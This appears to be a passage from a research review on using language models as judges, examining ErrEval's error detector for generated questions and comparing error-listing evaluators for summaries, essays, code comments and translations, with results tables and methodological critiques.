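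The labels don't give an error's severity or span, but some of them nearly amount to a score. The lowest score for answer consistency means that the given answer can't answer the question, and "Off Target Answer" means nearly the same, so a judge could improve on this criterion just by copying the detector's label.

### Training the detector

The detector is a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that is much smaller than the judges. Fu and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger version in several rounds:

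1. GPT-4o received one of 20 questions that people had labelled with errors, and wrote a question with the same errors about another passage.
2. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Pro each rated their confidence that the new question contained those errors. The question stayed in the set if at least two of them gave a confidence of 0.8 or more. This produced 1,800 training examples.
3. The detector learned to predict the labels. A second small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct labels from ones that the researchers had deliberately altered.
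4. Both models then examined unlabelled questions by ordinary question generators. Labels that both models were confident about went straight into the training set, and people checked some of the doubtful ones first.
5. The researchers trained both models again on the larger set and repeated the process.

Two formulas identify the doubtful labels. With pₑ for the detector's confidence and pᵥ for the verifier's,

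uncertainty = 1 − |pₑ − 0.5|

inconsistency = |pₑ − pᵥ|

Uncertainty is highest when the detector's confidence is 0.5. If the detector is 0.9 confident that a question has a factual error and the verifier gives that label only 0.2, the uncertainty is a modest 0.6 but the inconsistency is 0.7. The inconsistency formula can therefore catch confident mistakes that the uncertainty formula would miss.

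The training set grew to 3,870 examples by the fifth round. Accuracy fell in that round, so Fu and colleagues used the detector from the fourth round. They measured accuracy on 140 questions with hand-labelled errors, and also prompted two of the judges to find the errors without training them.

| Model | F1 | Questions with every label correct | Share of reported labels that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
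| Larger detector | 81.2% | 75.7% | 17.5% |
| Smaller detector | 71.5% | 67.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 53.8% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| LLaMA-3, prompted | 26.1% | 8.6% | 77.3% |

The detectors' figures are probably too high, because Fu and colleagues tested the detectors on the same 140 questions they used to decide when to stop training and which round to keep. The sample is also small. The larger detector labelled 92 questions perfectly after the third round, 106 after the fourth and 99 after the fifth, and some of that variation is likely to be chance.

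The comparison with GPT-4o isn't quite fair either, because the detector had learned to apply these labels from thousands of examples and GPT-4o had none. The examples showed, for instance, when a question counts as vague and when it counts as asking for missing information.

### What the judge receives

ErrEval adds the labels relevant to the criterion, and their definitions, to the plain step-by-step prompt. It also adds a first step instructing the judge to consider the labels, with a warning that they "may not be fully accurate".

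Fu and colleagues describe the prompt without labels as chain-of-thought, but in their printed examples the judge gives the score before the reason. If the models wrote their output in that order, the reason can't have affected the score, and the baseline was closer to plain scoring than the term suggests. A judge that reasoned before scoring might have gained less from the labels.

In one example, the passage reports that the 400 richest Americans have more wealth than half of all Americans combined. The given answer is "400", and the generated question is "How many percent of Americans are not rich?" The passage doesn't give that percentage, and people gave the question a 1 for answerability.

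Without a diagnosis, LLaMA-3 rated the question definitely answerable. Its explanation was that everyone outside the richest 400 must be "not rich", and it treated this as an answer. The detector labeled the question "Information Not Mentioned". With this label in the prompt, LLaMA-3 gave the question a 1, with the explanation that the passage doesn't mention the percentage of Americans who are not rich.

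The new score is right, but the explanation closely follows the label's definition, so LLaMA-3 may have rechecked the passage or just accepted the label. The question also doesn't fit the answer "400", which isn't a percentage. The judge would receive that error only when scoring answer consistency, because "Off Target Answer" isn't linked to answerability.

A diagnosis can also raise a score. One passage describes two magazines, *Gael* from Belgium and *Fitness* from the United States. A model generated a question about whether both were based in the United States, and the given answer was "no". The question was sound, but LLaMA-3 gave it a 1 for answer consistency, apparently because the answer was negative. When the detector reported "No Error", LLaMA-3 gave the question a 3, the same score people had given it.

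### The three test sets

The main test set comes from *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a paper by some of the same researchers. It has 3,000 questions about 200 passages from two older collections, SQuAD and HotpotQA. Each passage has 15 questions, one from the original collection and 14 generated by BART, T5, Flan-T5 and GPT models in various configurations. Three postgraduate students rated every question from 1 to 3 on the seven criteria.

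The students agreed poorly at first, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.56 depending on the criterion. They then reviewed and discussed the questions they had disagreed on, which raised alpha to between 0.43 and 0.80. Some of that increase must come from the discussion, so the final figures overstate how well independent raters would agree.

Most questions in QGEval are good. The average score out of 3 was 2.59 for answer consistency, 2.79 for answerability and 2.99 for relevance. On relevance, the 3,000 questions together fell about 27 points short of full marks, so a correlation on that criterion depends on very few questions.

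The SimQG dataset, from *QSTS* (Gollapalli and Ng, 2022), is smaller. Three crowdworkers rated each of 500 questions generated by three models for fluency, relevance and answerability. Only 13 were not fluent, 16 were irrelevant and 45 were unanswerable.

The third set, SQuAD 2.0, tests only whether the judge can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write unanswerable questions that looked answerable. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which a careless reader might give as the answer. About half of the questions in the development set are unanswerable, and Fu and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from it. Because people wrote these questions, they test whether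 the detector can handle errors that didn't come from a question generator.

### Gains for all four judges

The table shows the results with the larger detector. For QGEval and SimQG, the figures are Pearson correlations with human scores, averaged over the criteria and multiplied by 100. For SQuAD 2.0, they are the percentages of questions the judge classified correctly.

| Judge | QGEval: plain | QGEval: diagnosis | SimQG: plain | SimQG: diagnosis | SQuAD 2.0: plain | SQuAD 2.0: diagnosis |
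|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 23.8 | 32.0 | 42.8 | 46.1 | 62.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 34.1 | 37.4 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 74.4 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 34.6 | 48.7 | 50.8 | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37.0 | 40.9 | 54.1 | 56.1 | 78.5 | 80.4 |

Every judge improved on every test set. On QGEval, the gain was 8.2 points for LLaMA-3, 3.9 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.3 for Qwen3 and 1.5 for GPT-4o. The consistency across judges and test sets is better evidence than any one of the smaller gains. GPT-4o's improvement on SQuAD 2.0, for example, amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 1,000.

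The weakest judge gained the most on QGEval, as in the translation studies, but the pattern isn't consistent. Claude had the highest correlation without a diagnosis but still gained more than GPT-4o or Qwen3. On SQuAD 2.0, Qwen3 gained more than LLaMA-3.

Choosing a better judge mattered more than adding a diagnosis to a weak one. On all three test sets, LLaMA-3 with a diagnosis did worse than every other judge without one. That includes Qwen3, which is about the same size and costs as little to run.

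The SQuAD 2.0 results combine two kinds of mistake, accepting unanswerable questions and rejecting answerable ones. Balanced accuracy, which counts both equally, also rose for all four judges (from 66.4% to 71.6% for LLaMA-3). So the judges became better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but the published figures don't show whether they also became less lenient.

### Where diagnosis helped most and least

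The largest gains on QGEval were on criteria that measure whether a question fits its passage and answer. LLaMA-3's correlation rose by 15.7 points on answer consistency and by 12.7 on answerability, and Claude's rose by 10.1 on answer consistency. Every judge's correlation on conciseness also rose, by 3.9 to 8.1 points, although only one fault in the taxonomy is linked to conciseness.

The judges' correlations improved least on relevance, and some fell. On QGEval, the relevance correlation fell by 0.8 points for Qwen3 and 0.1 for GPT-4o, and on SimQG it fell by 1.1 for Claude. With the smaller detector, it fell by 1.7 for Qwen3 and 0.5 for GPT-4o on QGEval, and Claude's correlation on fluency did not change.

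One reason may be that hardly any questions had low relevance scores. Another is that ErrEval's taxonomy has no label for questions about unimportant details, which QGEval's raters gave a 2 for relevance. The only fault linked to relevance is "Off Topic", so a detector could correctly find none of the ten faults in a question that deserves a 2.

Some older metrics that don't prompt a judge for a score still outperformed the judges on individual criteria. RQUGE, which has a question-answering model try to answer the question, had a correlation of 56.1 on answer consistency, compared with 53.3 for the best judge with a diagnosis. GPTScore, which measures how probable the question is given the passage, had a correlation of 41.6 on relevance, while no judge exceeded 25.

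Two other systems in the comparison, InstructScore and TIGERScore, also diagnose errors, but they deduct fixed penalties for them. Their average correlations were 17.7 and 14.5 on QGEval, well below all four plain judges in the table, and 28.1 and 23.0 on SimQG, also below all four. Both beat Prometheus 2, a model trained to score text directly, on SimQG, and InstructScore also beat it on QGEval. These results show that listing errors isn't enough to make a good judge. They are weaker evidence about fixed penalties, because the systems also use different models and weren't designed for this task.

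### Does the accuracy of the diagnosis matter?

If diagnosis improves the scores, a better diagnosis should improve them more. Fu and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-3 as the judge, on the 300 questions they had labelled by hand. They gave it the detector's labels from each round of training, then the human labels.

| Error labels in the prompt | Average correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
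| None | 29.3% |
| Best detector | 46.2% |
| Human labels | 50.4% |

The correlation rose with each round up to the fourth and fell slightly in the fifth, when the detector had become less accurate. This pattern is the study's best evidence that the content of the labels matters. If the benefit came only from a longer prompt or a reminder to look for errors, labels from the early rounds should have helped as much as later ones.

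The best detector achieved about 80% of the gain from human labels, so better detection could add only about four more points on these 300 questions. Even with human labels, LLaMA-3's scores were far from matching human scores. Part of the remaining gap must come from how the judge used the labels, from the labels' omission of severity (which leaves open whether a score should be 1 or 2), and from inconsistency in the human scores.

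The evidence from the full test set is weaker. The larger detector's F1 was almost ten points higher than the smaller one's, but switching between them changed the judges' average correlations on QGEval by at most 0.8 points. On SimQG, Claude did better with the smaller detector. With the best detector, LLaMA-3 gained 16.9 points on the 300 questions but only 8.2 on all 3,000. Fu and colleagues based their taxonomy partly on those 300 questions, so it may suit them unusually well. Correlations over so few questions are also unstable.

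The paper also reports an earlier experiment in which human error labels improved agreement by an average of 56.6% in relative terms across the criteria. This result is separate from the rise from 29.3% to 50.4% in the table, which is a gain of 21.1 percentage points, or 72% in relative terms.

Human labels also make the judge's task much easier, because someone who labels a question "No Error" has more or less said that it deserves a 3. A useful comparison would be a program that gives a 3 when the detector reports no relevant fault and a lower score otherwise. Fu and colleagues don't report results for such a program, so it isn't clear how much the judge adds to the labels.

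### Most poor questions still got full marks

Fu and colleagues measured LLaMA-3's overestimation rate, the share of poor questions to which it gave a 3, on QGEval with the larger detector.

| Criterion | No diagnosis | With diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 83.1% | 75.4% |
| Answerability | 83.7% | 71.7% |
| Answer consistency | 93.5% | 81.3% |

Diagnosis reduced overrating on all three criteria, but LLaMA-3 still gave full marks to about three-quarters of the poor questions. A developer using it to filter out questions that don't fit their answers would still keep four out of five of those questions.

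These rates alone can't show whether the judge got better at recognising poor questions or just became stricter. Fu and colleagues also looked at how adding a diagnosis changed the QGEval scores that were already correct without one. Of these, 97.58% stayed the same, 1.96% fell by one or two points, and 0.46% rose by a point. Since almost all the correct scores stayed the same while the overestimation rate for answerability fell by 12 percentage points, the judge didn't lower its scores indiscriminately.

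When most questions are good, wrongly marking down even 2% of them can outweigh the benefit of catching more poor ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are poor on answerability. Diagnosis would reduce the number of overrated questions from 84 to 72, which is 12 fewer mistakes. If the judge had scored all 900 good questions correctly before and now marked down 2% of them, it would make 18 new mistakes. The true balance may be better, because "No Error" labels also correct some scores that were too low, and the 2% isn't specific to answerability.

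A judge that often ignored the labels would also produce a high share of unchanged scores. Most of the correct scores were probably 3s for good questions, and a correct diagnosis would not change them.

Fu and colleagues report overestimation rates only for LLaMA-3, which may be an unusually lenient judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that, on a different task, LLaMA-3-8B scored responses an average of 23.0 points higher than people did, compared with 9.5 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B, another small model. Diagnosis may do less to reduce overrating in judges that are less lenient to begin with.

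### When the label is wrong, and when the judge ignores it

About one in six of the larger detector's labels was false on the 140 development questions. The effect of a false label depends on the judge, as two of the published examples show.

In one example, a passage about civil disobedience mentions Sophocles' play *Antigone*. The question asks for the play's name, and the answer is "Antigone". The detector wrongly reported "Off Target Answer", but LLaMA-3 still gave the question a 3.

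In the other, the question asks whether Butea or Pinus, two genera of plants, has more species. The passage lists 126 accepted species names for Pinus and says that Butea has two species, or perhaps four or five. The detector wrongly reported a factual error. LLaMA-3 had correctly given the question full marks for consistency, but the false label led it to lower the score and to support the label by falsely claiming that the passage doesn't say how many species Butea has.

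This weakens one argument for diagnosis, that it makes scores easier to check. An explanation that agrees with the label may just justify it, so a reader still has to compare the explanation with the passage.

The judge can also ignore correct labels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that judges sometimes overlook the diagnosis and keep their original score, since nothing in the prompt forces them to use it, but the paper doesn't report how often this happens. When LLaMA-3 gave a poor question full marks despite ErrEval, either the detector had missed the error or the judge had ignored the label. Counting the two cases separately would show whether to improve the detector or the prompt. Stronger wording might make judges act on more correct labels, but it would probably also make them accept more false ones.

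### Familiar errors and ageing judges

The detector's training data resembles the test data. BART, T5 and Flan-T5 models generated its unlabelled questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA, and most of QGEval's questions came from the same families of models and the same two collections. Fu and colleagues don't say whether they kept QGEval's passages out of the training set. Even if no passages overlap, the detector was trained on the kinds of errors these generators tend to make.

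The results on the other test sets partly address this concern. Two of SimQG's three generators were not used for training, and the average relative gain on SimQG was 4.5%, compared with 13.2% on QGEval. The gain may have been smaller because the detector works best on familiar generators, but correlations on SimQG were also higher already, which left less room for improvement. The gains on SQuAD 2.0 show that the detector can recognise some errors in questions written by people. All three test sets consist of questions about Wikipedia passages, so they provide no evidence about textbooks, medical texts or news.

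The judges are old models, and two of the four have only about 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o was the best of them on SQuAD 2.0 and gained the least there. A current model may already notice most missing information and mismatched answers, in which case a small detector that is wrong about one label in six could make its judgments worse overall. These results can't settle the question because the study didn't include a judge that was much better than its detector.

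### Would the judge do as well with its own list?

Unlike a plain judge, ErrEval's judge is given named errors before it scores, and those errors come from a model trained to identify them. Having the same judge list the errors itself before scoring the question would separate the effects of these two differences. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 look for errors, but only to compare them with the trained detector. They don't report what scores the judges would have given with those lists.

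LLaMA-3's own list would probably have been useless, since more than three-quarters of the labels it reported were false. GPT-4o's might have helped a little. Either model might have found more errors with a better prompt. *BenchMarker* (2026) is a toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice questions for 19 flaws, such as ambiguous terms or more than one right answer. The flaws come from a rubric that educators have used for two decades, and each has its own prompt, with a definition, three flawed questions and three sound ones. The same approach would work with ErrEval's ten faults but would require ten prompts for every question.

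Better error detection alone would not settle the matter. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), a review of automated checks for such flaws, similarly notes that removing a flaw changes an exam question but is not by itself evidence about the scores students then get. The missing experiment is to have a judge score the same questions with no error list, with its own list and with the detector's list, and to report the overestimation rate each time. If the judge's own list worked about as well as the detector's, developers could use diagnosis for other kinds of text without first training a detector for each.

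## Does error diagnosis help with summaries, essays and other text?

Judges that list errors can agree with people fairly well on summaries and several other kinds of text, but so can good judges that don't. None of the studies below ran the same judge on the same texts with and without listing errors, so they can't show how much listing errors helps. Some compare an overall score with scores on separate criteria, but a gain from scoring criteria separately is not evidence that diagnosing errors helps.

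### Training models to write error reports

Researchers have trained small open models to write error reports. *INSTRUCTSCORE* (2023) introduced a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA that compares a text with a reference and gives each error's location, type and severity, with an explanation. Few human-written reports existed, so GPT-4 produced artificial ones as training examples. The model then wrote reports on real machine-written texts, and GPT-4 gave feedback on the faulty reports. The developers trained the model further on the explanations that best matched human judgement.

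Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TIGERScore*, wanted a model that could evaluate many kinds of text without a reference answer. They collected the output of more than 50 systems on six tasks and had GPT-4 report the errors. GPT-4 also wrote deliberately flawed texts to cover rarer errors. GPT-4 was given a reference answer when reporting errors, but the trained model would not have one, so the researchers removed explanations that relied on the reference. After this and other filtering, they trained two versions of Llama 2 on the remaining 42,484 examples.

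For each error, TIGERScore reports the location, an explanation, a suggested correction and a penalty of 0.5 to 5 points. The model sets the penalties, and the score is their sum. The table shows Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, for the larger version of TIGERScore and three other judges.

| Task | TIGERScore (13B) | InstructScore | GPT-4, prompted | Llama 2 chat (13B), prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
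| Summaries | 31.3 | 20.9 | 29.3 | 25.2 |
| Translations | 36.5 | 40.4 | 35.4 | 11.8 |
| Text from data | 36.4 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 23.5 |
| Long answers | 33.2 | 15.6 | 35.9 | 16.0 |
| Maths solutions | 21.6 | −3.9 | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| Following instructions | 41.8 | 13.9 | 49.5 | 19.5 |
| Stories | 35.3 | 13.5 | 25.7 | 21.5 |
| Average | 33.7 | 18.7 | 36.4 | 16.9 |

InstructScore did best on translations, one of the tasks it was meant for, and poorly on most of the others. TIGERScore's average was twice that of the prompted Llama 2 chat model, but TIGERScore had also been trained on tens of thousands of GPT-4's reports. Comparing it with a version trained on scores alone would have separated the effect of training from the effect of listing errors. Training on scores alone worked well in Fernandes and colleagues' translation study. For the long answers, the reference ratings also came from GPT-4,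 and using them favours a model that learned from GPT-4.

TIGERScore also reported errors in good texts. Jiang and colleagues ran the larger version on the reference answers, which should lose no points. It gave a perfect score to 95% of the long answers, but to only 48% of the summaries and 25% of the maths solutions. Most deductions from the summaries were small, and some of those summaries may have had real faults. Every maths solution that lost points lost at least two.

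Like Kocmi and colleagues, the researchers doubt that adding up penalties is fair to longer texts. A short answer that is completely wrong may count as a single error and lose at most five points, while a long, mostly sound answer with six one-point errors would lose six.

### Later tests on summaries and dialogue

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *OpeNLGauge*, let the judge choose the score after listing the errors. Their system uses six open models:

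1. Five models each examine the text for one criterion, such as factual consistency. They list the problems they find, with the span, an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5.
2. Each of the five then picks one of five grades, from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". The prompt tells them to justify any grade below the top with at least one error.
3. A program averages the five grades to get the score.
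4. The sixth model merges the five lists into one report for the reader.

The merged report doesn't affect the score, so a reader can't recompute the score from it. The researchers also trained a single model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on about 38,000 of the system's evaluations.

One of their tests used QAGS, a dataset in which people judged whether summaries of news articles were factually consistent with the articles. This task should suit error diagnosis well, because a judge can check each statement in a summary against the article. The correlations are averages over the dataset's two halves.

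| Judge | Names errors? | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| InstructScore | Yes | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | No | 0.25 |
| TIGERScore | Yes | 0.50 |
| OpeNLGauge's five models, taken singly | Yes | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| OpeNLGauge, single trained model | Yes | 0.64 |
| GPT-4, prompted | No | 0.64 |
| Themis | No | 0.67 |
| OpeNLGauge, average of five models | Yes | 0.68 |

On these tasks, judges that name errors aren't consistently better than judges that don't. InstructScore and TIGERScore, which both name errors, did much worse than GPT-4 prompted directly. Themis, which writes a short review without marking errors, almost matched the full OpeNLGauge system and beat it on SummEval, though it was trained partly on human ratings. Much of OpeNLGauge's lead over GPT-4 comes from averaging its five models' scores, since four of the models did worse than GPT-4 on their own and the fifth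 was only slightly better.

The small trained model improved on the Llama model it was based on, from 0.25 to 0.64. As with TIGERScore, this gain combines the effects of training and listing errors. Kartáč and colleagues also tested four changes to the prompt. Three altered the scales and one removed the rules, including the one about justifying grades, but none removed the error list.

Results on other texts were mixed. In a test on dialogue, directly prompted GPT-4 agreed best with people, and OpeNLGauge ranked between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On text simplification, a task missing from the small model's training data, the full system beat every other metric, including LENS, which specialises in simplification.

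Error reports have improved since 2023. Five experts checked the errors that three systems reported in 40 basketball game summaries generated from match statistics. The full OpeNLGauge system reported 366 errors, and 83% of the spans it marked contained a real error. TIGERScore reported 65 errors, of which 32% were real. Only 63% of OpeNLGauge's explanations were fully correct.

### Scoring by criteria without naming errors

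A judge could give the library summary 2 for accuracy, 3 for fluency and 3 for completeness without mentioning the wrong closing date. It would score more aspects of the text than a judge that gives one score, but it would still go straight from the text to a number for each. Someone checking the 2 for accuracy would have to find the mistake again.

He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, compared an overall score with a weighted score over several criteria, using the same judges for both. The judge first compares the criteria in pairs and states how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. These answers form a matrix A, and the weights w satisfy

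A w = λ w

where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If correctness is three times as important as clarity, for example, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A response with 8 for correctness and 6 for clarity then gets 7.5, and a response with 7 for both gets 7.

The judge may contradict itself, for instance by ranking correctness above clarity, clarity above style, and style above correctness. A consistency ratio, CR, measures this, with 0 for perfectly consistent comparisons. The researchers' combined method, DualJudge, uses the ratio to decide how far to trust the criteria:

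final score = α × criteria score + (1 − α) × direct score, with α = e^(−7 × CR)

At a ratio of 0, only the criteria score counts. At 0.15, the highest ratio the researchers accept, it counts for about 35%.

They tested this on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of responses, each labeled to show which response is better. The table shows how often each judge chose the better response when scoring responses from 1 to 10.

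| Judge | Direct score | DualJudge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4% | 87.2% |

The gains were large for the two weaker judges and disappeared for the strongest. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, since direct scores are whole numbers and can easily tie, while weighted scores rarely do. The paper's example is a pair of responses that tied under direct scoring. DualJudge also combines two judgements of each response, which might help even if both were direct scores. The method has no step for identifying errors, and JudgeBench's labels are not human ratings, so the result shows only that considering several criteria can help weaker judges choose between two responses.

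### Essays

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on almost 40,000 student essays from three datasets. One dataset has a single human score for each essay, and the other two have separate scores for traits such as grammar and organisation. The prompt either named only what to score or included the full scoring guide. These are the quadratically weighted kappas for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged across traits for the two datasets that score them separately.

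| Dataset | Scores per essay | Short prompt | Full scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DREsS | 3 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 6 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Agreement was best where the model gave one overall score, but the number of scores may not be the reason, because the datasets contain different essays by different kinds of students. The effect of the scoring guide is more reliable evidence, because the model scored the same essays both ways. The full guide improved agreement on the single score but reduced it when the model scored six traits. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another.

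None of the prompts asked the model to list errors, but the results suggest a problem for error diagnosis. Grammar mistakes are easy to name and mark, yet grammar was the ELLIPSE trait on which the model agreed least with people, with a kappa of 0.20. With the short prompt, it scored grammar 1.04 points too low on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. It scored cohesion, where faults are harder to identify, only 0.12 points too low, with a kappa of 0.57. The researchers attribute the harsh grammar scores to people forgiving mistakes when the message is clear. If so, asking the model to list every grammar mistake could make it harsher still, unless each mistake lowers the score only slightly. The researchers leave open whether asking for evidence before the score would reduce the bias.

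*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) had three models score 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in their second language. Human experts had scored the same texts on nine criteria. Grammar was among the criteria on which the models came closest to the experts. The models were also relatively close on vocabulary and on the choice and citation of sources, and furthest off on the use of connecting words.

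These models normally gave a score and then a comment. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Llama 3 comment first, which is close to a test of diagnosis because the comments usually point out problems. 96% of GPT-4o's scores and 81% of Llama 3's stayed within one point of the originals. They were testing how stable the scores were and did not report whether the new scores were closer to the experts'.

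Each model also named a problem in nearly every comment it wrote, while two of the three main human assessors did so in 56% and 63% of theirs. When each criterion had its own prompt, the models named an average of six to eight problems per comment, compared with one to four for the human assessors. Many of the extra problems may be real, since people have limited time and patience to list them. But a formula that deducted points for each problem would give much lower scores than the experts did.

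### Error types as separate questions

*REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025) is a Russian dataset of 1,003 user requests, each with two model responses. Three annotators compared the responses on ten error types, including factual mistakes, repetition, self-contradiction and switching to another language. For each type, they judged whether one response was better, both were good or both were bad. They also chose the better response overall.

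This is closer to error diagnosis than scoring essay traits is, but nobody marks specific errors. An annotator can prefer one response for factual accuracy without identifying a false statement. Eight judges answered the same questions, one per prompt, after writing a comparison of the two responses. The researchers did not test whether answering the ten specific questions first would improve the overall verdict.

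They measured the judges by macro F1, which averages F1 over the four possible answers. Without an example in the prompt, the best judge for each question scored as follows.

| Question | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Factual mistakes | 52.3% |
| Following the request | 47.9% |
| Overall verdict | 47.5% |
| Irrelevant material | 45.3% |
| Repetition | 41.0% |
| Sudden interruption | 40.7% |
| Switching language | 20.1% |
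| Fluency | 11.2% |
| Harmful content | 9.5% |
| Refusing a reasonable request | 5.9% |
| Self-contradiction | 5.5% |

Random guessing would score about 10% to 25%, depending on how common each answer is, so the last three results are worse than chance. The most likely reason is that the annotators usually found both responses equally good on these points, while the judges picked a winner anyway. That would be a form of false error report. Each figure is based on only 20 requests, which the researchers chose because all the annotators agreed on them.

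Dividing a judgement into specific questions also doesn't necessarily make the answers more reliable. When Pugachev and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, seven of the eight judges changed their overall verdict less often than their verdict on any error type. The best judge changed its overall verdict in 19% of cases, but its verdicts on specific error types in 24% to 36%.

### Twenty-six kinds of error in code comments

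The largest set of error labels comes from Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*. Five models wrote 12,500 comments explaining pieces of code, in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. Experts marked the errors in each comment and rated it correct, partially correct or incorrect. The taxonomy has 26 error types, including grammar mistakes, invented facts and comments that continue past their natural end.

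Eight language-model judges received the generated comments along with the original human-written ones, and returned a list of error types and an overall rating. All four prompts tested asked for errors, so the study has no judge that gave only an overall rating for comparison. The best judges' agreement with the experts reached a weighted kappa of about 0.6 to 0.8 in some languages, but no judge reached 0.3 in Chinese.

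Listing errors did not prevent overrating in languages other than English, where the judges were more likely to accept comments that the experts had rejected. In English, the judges tended to rate comments lower than the experts did. The judges were also poor at detecting language errors, which were up to 15 times as common outside English.

Katzy and colleagues expected 26 error types to be too many for a judge to apply at once, so one of their prompts split the list into seven groups of at most nine types and ran the judge once for each group. This roughly doubled the number of errors reported, which was the main reason the judge found more of the errors that experts had marked. However, the overall ratings agreed with the experts much less than before. Much of the drop came from how the seven results were combined, because one false report in any group could lower the final rating. A long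 taxonomy therefore causes problems whether it is applied all at once or in groups. Xu and colleagues similarly found that describing more error types led to more false reports in translations.

Some judges also returned unusable answers. When prompted to reason step by step, Qwen3-VL-235B gave correctly formatted but empty answers for more than 80% of the Dutch comments and 60% of the Polish ones. A formula that deducts points for each listed error could have given all those comments full marks.

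A judge can also work without a taxonomy. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe in their own words the main problem in each of 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, maths and question answering. GPT-4o identified the right problem in 66% of cases, according to another model that compared its descriptions with human ones. The models had a reference answer for each output. All the outputs were known to be faulty, so the test could not show whether the models would report problems in good texts. The method gives developers a summary of common faults but no scores.

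### Which texts suit diagnosis?

Error diagnosis should work best when a judge can check a text against a source, as with summaries and descriptions of data. It should help less with style or originality, where a text can be mediocre without containing a mistake. The results only partly support this.

In REPA, the judges did better on factual mistakes than on fluency, as expected. But they did worst on self-contradiction, which can be checked without any source. TIGERScore did worst on maths solutions, which are easier to verify than almost any other text, and better on stories than on summaries. A fault being checkable in principle doesn't help if the judge can't check it. The story result may not apply to current models, since the stories came from a 2021 test set and many probably had obvious faults such as repetition.

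Error diagnosis works better for faults that judges can recognise from the text alone. In the code comments, the judges were fairly reliable at detecting runnable code, web addresses and personal information. They were much weaker at detecting invented facts, even though they had the code to check them against.

Omissions are hard to judge even when there is a source. If a summary of the library notice left out the reopening date, there would be no wrong words to mark, and the judge would have to decide whether readers need the date. The code-comment judges found many of the omissions that experts had marked, but the experts had not marked most of the omissions the judges reported. A summary has to leave things out, so a judge that treats every omission as an error will penalise good summaries for being short.

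An error list can cover style if the judge may mark anything that weakens the text. Kartáč and colleagues define errors this broadly. In one of their examples, a judge assessing conciseness marks the opening words "According to the summary provided" as an error because they add nothing to the answer. This works when the fault is in particular words. But an unoriginal story has no such passage, so a judge that must justify every deduction would have to blame a sentence that is fine in itself or give the story full marks.

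## How well do models find errors and judge how serious they are?

A judge can miss an error even when it lies in particular words. It can also report errors that don't exist or treat a serious error as trivial. Recent models find many serious errors but miss many small ones, and they sometimes describe an error correctly but deduct far too little for it. People also disagree about errors, which limits how closely any judge can match them, but models fail even on some texts where people agree almost perfectly.

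### Marking errors in translations

Almaghout and colleagues, at Apple, compared the errors that four models marked in translations with those that professional annotators marked. The models received nearly the same instructions as the people and no worked examples, because examples hadn't improved agreement. The study used three collections, made up mostly of long texts:

- WMT 2023 translations in two language pairs, with three sets of human MQM annotations
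- Apple's own collection of web texts in 70 language pairs, with two sets of human MQM annotations
- WMT 2025 translations in 14 language pairs, with human ESA annotations

At least 80% of the positions the models gave for errors didn't match the words they quoted, so the researchers searched each text for the quoted words instead.

The table shows F1 on the WMT 2023 texts. In the first row, overlapping marks count as a match; in the other rows, they must also have the same severity or type.

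| Errors compared | Between people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

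Three of the four models came close to the level of agreement between people on major errors, but none got much beyond half that level on minor errors. Some of the gap on minor errors may come from models misjudging severity rather than missing errors, since a model that found a minor error but called it major got no credit in the minor-error results. The models did worst on rare error types. For example, all four scored zero on text left untranslated, where people reached 0.12.

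Missing minor errors matters most when the translations are good, and Almaghout and colleagues point out that such errors increasingly distinguish the best systems.

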